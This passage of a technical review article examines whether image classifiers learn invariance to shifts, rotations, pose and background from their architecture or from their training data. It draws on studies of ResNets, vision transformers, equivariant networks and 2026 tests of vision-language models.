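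The case against architecture is weaker, because the two models differed in much more than convolution. The ViT, ViT-L/16, has about 300 million weights and reached 80 per cent accuracy, while ResNet18 has about 12 million and reached 70 per cent. The two models may also have learned from different amounts of data. Bouchacourt and colleagues took the trained ViT from timm, a public library of image models. They describe it as trained on ImageNet but do not say whether it first learned from a larger collection. Hugging Face's page for the library's current version, *vit_large_patch16_224.augreg_in21k_ft_in1k*, lists both ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images, and ordinary ImageNet as training data.

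The team's ViT may also have learned from the larger ImageNet-21k collection, but its accuracy of 80 per cent is not enough to tell. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' ViT-L/16 reached 76.5 per cent when trained on ImageNet alone and 85.2 per cent after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, but PyTorch's version, *vit_l_16*, reached 79.7 per cent with ImageNet alone. If the team's ViT was pre-trained on the larger collection, its small lead in shift invariance could come from the extra images, its size or its architecture. The comparison still shows that a network can learn to ignore shifts without convolution, but not how much convolution would matter between models of equal size trained on the same images.

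The untrained networks do not settle whether invariance comes from data or architecture, because they show only how invariant each architecture is before training. An architecture could also affect how quickly a network learns an invariance, or how many images it needs. Measuring these effects would require training both kinds of network on smaller and larger sets of photographs.

Bouchacourt and her co-authors acknowledge that they studied only ImageNet and that other metrics might add to their conclusions. They also note that their search for factors of variation is limited in capturing realistic changes in what a picture shows. They tested only edits to a finished photograph, such as shifting it or altering its colours. They did not measure whether the networks could ignore a change in a dog's pose, or a view of it from behind.

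## Later tests of the claim and its bearing on robustness

The 2021 comparison covered one ResNet and one ViT. In 2022, Gruver and colleagues measured 410 trained classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mixers, which combine image patches through fully connected layers instead of attention.

### Architecture in 410 classifiers

The team measured how fast a classifier's output changes as the image begins to move. If Tₜ shifts an image x by a distance t, and a classifier f has n outputs, the local equivariance error is the average over images of

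‖d/dt f(Tₜ(x))‖² / n, taken at t = 0.

The double bars stand for the length of the vector of n rates of change. For example, if a shift of 0.01 pixels changes one output by 0.002, that output's rate of change is 0.2 per pixel. A fully invariant classifier has an error of zero. For an inner layer that produces a feature map, the calculation first shifts the map back, so features that move with the image don't count as errors.

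Gruver and colleagues used tiny shifts because they held that whole-pixel shifts, as in the 2021 experiments, reveal no aliasing at all. That is too strong, since one-pixel shifts had already revealed the aliasing that subsampling causes. But whole-pixel shifts don't reveal aliasing in layers that keep the grid at full resolution. For example, setting negative values to zero gives the same result whether it is done before or after a one-pixel shift, but not a half-pixel shift.

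More accurate classifiers had lower errors, and the team found no significant difference in error between convolutional networks and others of equal accuracy. The same was true for rotation and shear. Two other measures, which used shifts of up to ten pixels, gave similar trends. These results support the 2021 view that architecture makes little difference to the invariance of a trained network. However, a comparison at equal accuracy cannot show whether convolution lets a network reach that accuracy with fewer training images.

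The results also suggest that not all learned invariance comes from variation in the images. A newer training recipe lowered the error of ResNeXt-50, a close relative of the 50-layer ResNet, by about as much as adding a blur before subsampling did. Much of the recipe's success comes from blending pairs of training images and pasting parts of one into another, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

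The result for rotation seems to conflict with the 2021 finding that training reduces rotation invariance. But the 2021 team compared trained networks with untrained ones, while Gruver and colleagues compared trained networks with each other and used only tiny rotations. Modern augmentation also often includes rotation, so many of the more accurate networks had probably trained on rotated images.

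Learned invariance was weaker on unfamiliar images. Errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images such as tissue slides. Convolutional networks and ViTs deteriorated by similar amounts, so convolution gave no advantage.

### Inner layers and disputed measures

Two networks can have equally stable outputs and still process a shifted image differently in their intermediate layers. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, gave each layer two scores between 0 and 1. The equivariance score is high if a linear map can recover the features of the original image from those of the transformed image. The invariance score is high only if the features also stay in the same places.

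In a 101-layer ResNet, the equivariance score fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end, where the invariance score reached 0.14. In a ViT, equivariance rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 and then fell to 0.47, while invariance stayed between about 0.03 and 0.06. These differences are compatible with the outputs of the 410 classifiers being equally stable. Lin and colleagues left out the ViT's class token, an extra list of numbers from which the model usually makes its prediction. Their test also favours the ResNet in its last layers. They shifted images by at most 5 per cent, or 11 pixels in a 224-pixel-wide image. A cell in the ResNet's final grid covers 32 pixels and a ViT patch covers 16, so the same shift is a larger fraction of a patch.

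Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, found that the local equivariance error and the equivariance score of Lin and colleagues can both fail on networks with built-in symmetry. They tested four networks on sets of points, including one that was exactly equivariant to rotation. A version of the local equivariance error ranked this network last, with an error of 0.9999, and an untrained network first, with 0.2518. The measure assumed the wrong rule for how the equivariant network's features should change, while the untrained network scored well because its features hardly depended on the input. The equivariance score fell sharply when a rotation mixed a network's feature channels as well as moving features around the grid.

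This criticism mostly does not apply to the comparison of 410 classifiers, which used the classifiers' final outputs. The right rule for those outputs is known, since they should stay the same. The criticism matters more for inner layers, where the right rule may be unknown.

Schlesinger and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require the rule. They compute how similar each image's features are to those of every other image, then repeat this after rotating all the images. If a rotation rearranges every image's features in the same way, as the shift operator does, these similarities do not change and the test gives a score of 1. The test cannot distinguish equivariance from invariance, and it largely misses aliasing.

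By this measure, training on rotated images made the last layer more consistent under rotation in most tasks. The exception was the task of adding colour to grey images, probably because it depends more on texture than on position. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained an 18-layer ResNet on slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled images. Invariance in its deepest layer rose from about 0.28 to 0.41, and equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62.

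The 2021 finding that augmentation adds little therefore applies only to the crops and flips that the team tested. These don't tilt objects, so they were unlikely to teach a network to ignore rotation.

### When built-in symmetry improves accuracy

The strongest evidence for building symmetry into a network concerns accuracy. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) modified ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to make it exactly equivariant to quarter turns. The modified network's embedding has four blocks, one for each orientation. A quarter turn of the image moves each block to the next position, and the last block to the first. This is the shift operator with K = 4, apart from the order of the entries.

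The team trained both networks from scratch on nine datasets of about 3,300 to 262,000 images, with three random starting points for each. The equivariant network had about a sixth of the parameters but was more accurate in all 27 comparisons, by 10.26 points on average. The team also tried adding quarter turns to the standard network's training images, and giving the equivariant network an output that quarter turns cannot change. The last column of the table comes from a separate test of the trained networks.

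| Network | Mean accuracy from scratch (%) | Predictions unchanged by quarter turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.26 | 66 |
| Standard, trained with quarter turns | 49.55 | 90 |
| Equivariant | 67.52 | 69 |
| Equivariant, with invariant output | 62.55 | 100 (by design) |

The most accurate network was hardly more invariant than the standard one, and augmentation made predictions much more stable but less accurate. The test images were mostly in their usual orientation, which can help identify an object. When Hölzl and colleagues averaged the final layer's weights over the four blocks, so that it could no longer use orientation, the equivariant network lost 9.19 points. Its advantage therefore did not come from ignoring rotation. It more likely came from applying each filter in four orientations, so the network doesn't have to learn the same pattern four times.

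If so, the advantage should shrink as training images become more plentiful, and it did. For a dataset of N images, the fitted gain in percentage points was

52.74 − 9.72 log₁₀ N.

The formula gives a gain of 13.9 points for 10,000 images, 4.1 for 100,000 and none at about 267,000. But the datasets differ in subject matter as well as size, so the formula can't separate the two effects. The biggest gain, 27.87 points, was on photographs of aircraft, where the standard network reached only 29 per cent and had the most room to improve. The break-even point is also extrapolated, since it lies just beyond the largest dataset. In a second comparison, between two transformers, the equivariant one gained 10.54 points on average. Its advantage again tended to shrink with more data, but with only nine datasets the trend was not statistically significant.

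Pretraining on the general photographs in ImageNet more than made up for the lack of built-in equivariance in the standard ConvNeXt. After both versions had been pretrained, the equivariant one was less accurate on all nine datasets, by 2.84 points on average.

Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, varied the amount of training data within a single collection of aerial images, which kept the subject matter constant. The equivariant ViTs were clearly more accurate than an ordinary one when trained on 10 per cent of the images, about 2,400, but accuracy was practically the same with all 24,320. The formula from the nine datasets predicts an advantage of about ten points at that size, so 267,000 is not a general threshold. The models were very small, with at most half a million parameters, and the task may need fewer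 examples.

An architecture can also make some invariances easier to learn than others. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a plain transformer on three-dimensional shapes made of points, with a limited number of transformed copies of each. They measured its accuracy and how much its predicted probabilities changed under the transformation. A few copies were enough for shifts and changes of scale, while rotations needed somewhat more. Transformations that distort angles, such as shear, needed far more copies and still gave worse results.

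The transformer also worked on larger shifts than it had trained on. DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately before combining them, did little better than guessing on those shifts. Both networks had trained on the same kinds of transformed shapes, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. The shapes were sets of coordinates rather than photographs, but the experiment shows that architecture can affect how far a learned invariance extends.

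### Robustness to pose, background and size

Bouchacourt and Morcos also co-wrote *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) with Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues. The study examined changes to the scene itself rather than to a finished photograph. The team rendered 50 three-dimensional objects in each of 54 classes and varied their pose, position, size, background and lighting colour, producing more than 7 million images.

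For each factor, the researchers chose one usual value and trained on images with that value. They then tested each model on new objects with the usual value and with other values. The robustness gap is the drop in accuracy from the usual value to the others. They tested eleven pretrained models using both linear evaluation, which trains only a new final layer on the rendered images, and finetuning, which continues training the whole network.

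| Factor varied | Average gap, linear evaluation (points) | Average gap, finetuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.03 | 49.99 |
| Background | 26.17 | 22.09 |
| Size | 22.69 | 20.20 |
| Position | 5.79 | 6.36 |
| Lighting colour | 2.08 | 3.22 |
| Average | 19.75 | 20.37 |

Under linear evaluation, the models' average accuracy was 72 per cent with the usual values and about 30 per cent when the pose changed. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the gaps for position and lighting colour were small because standard augmentations imitate these changes well. Editing pixels cannot easily turn an object or resize it against a fixed background.

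A small gap does not always mean a robust model. One masked autoencoder lost only 14 points under linear evaluation when pose changed, but its accuracy was 21 per cent to begin with.

Architecture again made little difference. With ImageNet pretraining and linear evaluation, the average gap was 20.76 points for a 50-layer ResNet and 20.61 for a ViT. After finetuning, the ViT's gap was somewhat smaller, at 16.59 points compared with 20.08 for the ResNet.

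More pretraining data helped only modestly. The team compared versions of four models pretrained on ImageNet and on the larger ImageNet-21k. On average, the larger collection reduced the gap by about 2.8 points under linear evaluation and 2.7 after finetuning, though under each method one of the four models did not improve. Even CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, lost 42 points from changes of pose under linear evaluation and 51 after finetuning. If robustness comes from data, a large number of images is evidently not enough, and the images also have to vary in the right way.

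### Transfer between objects and classes

The same team tested this by changing how much the rendered training images varied. This is close to the experiment missing from the 2021 paper, but the networks were pretrained on photographs, and the team measured accuracy rather than distances between embeddings.

When every training object appeared with some unusual values, the gaps shrank as the share of images with those values grew. Pose and size needed the most variation, and their gaps remained large even when half of the images were unusual. This supports the view that robustness depends on variation in the data.

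The benefit did not spread easily from one object to another. In the next experiment, only some of the training objects varied, while the rest kept the usual values. Varying 5 per cent of the objects made the models much less robust, raising the gaps for position and lighting colour to nearly 40 points, from about 5 and 2 points when none varied. The gaps narrowed again as more objects varied, and for some factors they were close to their minimum once half did.

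Transfer between classes was worse still. The researchers finetuned the models with variation in a single factor for a random half of the classes. For the other classes, the average gap was 50 points, compared with 20 when they finetuned without any variation. The gap for lighting colour rose from 3 points to 50.

One likely explanation is that the models learned to associate the variation with particular classes. If unusual lighting appears only with cars and lamps in training, a model may learn to use it as evidence of a car or a lamp, and so become less likely to recognize a chair under the same light. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for models losing existing robustness. Only classes very similar to the varied ones had smaller gaps.

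Training photographs of dogs from every side may therefore do little to help a model recognize chairs. The training data has to include variation for many objects in each class, or at least in closely related classes. A model that had learned a general rule for how objects look when they turn would not need such varied data.

### Vision-language models in 2026

The 2022 gaps were found in models that are now old. Many current systems are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues tested six of them in April 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They showed each model a picture and a rotated picture, and asked either what the object was or whether rotating the first picture could produce the second.

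All six models named every object in the photographs correctly, choosing from seven options. This is weak evidence of rotation invariance, because the upright original was also shown and a model could answer from it alone. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the question about rotation. The four open models, all from the Qwen family, scored between 50 and 78 per cent on photographs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.67 per cent.

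GPT-5.2 was the exception, scoring 99.5 per cent on photographs and 92.25 per cent on sketches. But on handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, it scored only 75.55 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.9 per cent. The models did best when they could recognise what the picture showed.

To answer the question about rotation correctly, a model needs features that preserve orientation, which an invariant embedding discards. A model can therefore score low on this question and still be excellent at recognizing objects.

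Qiu and colleagues rotated only flat pictures, so their results do not show whether current models still lose accuracy when an object turns in depth, the change that caused the largest gap in 2022.
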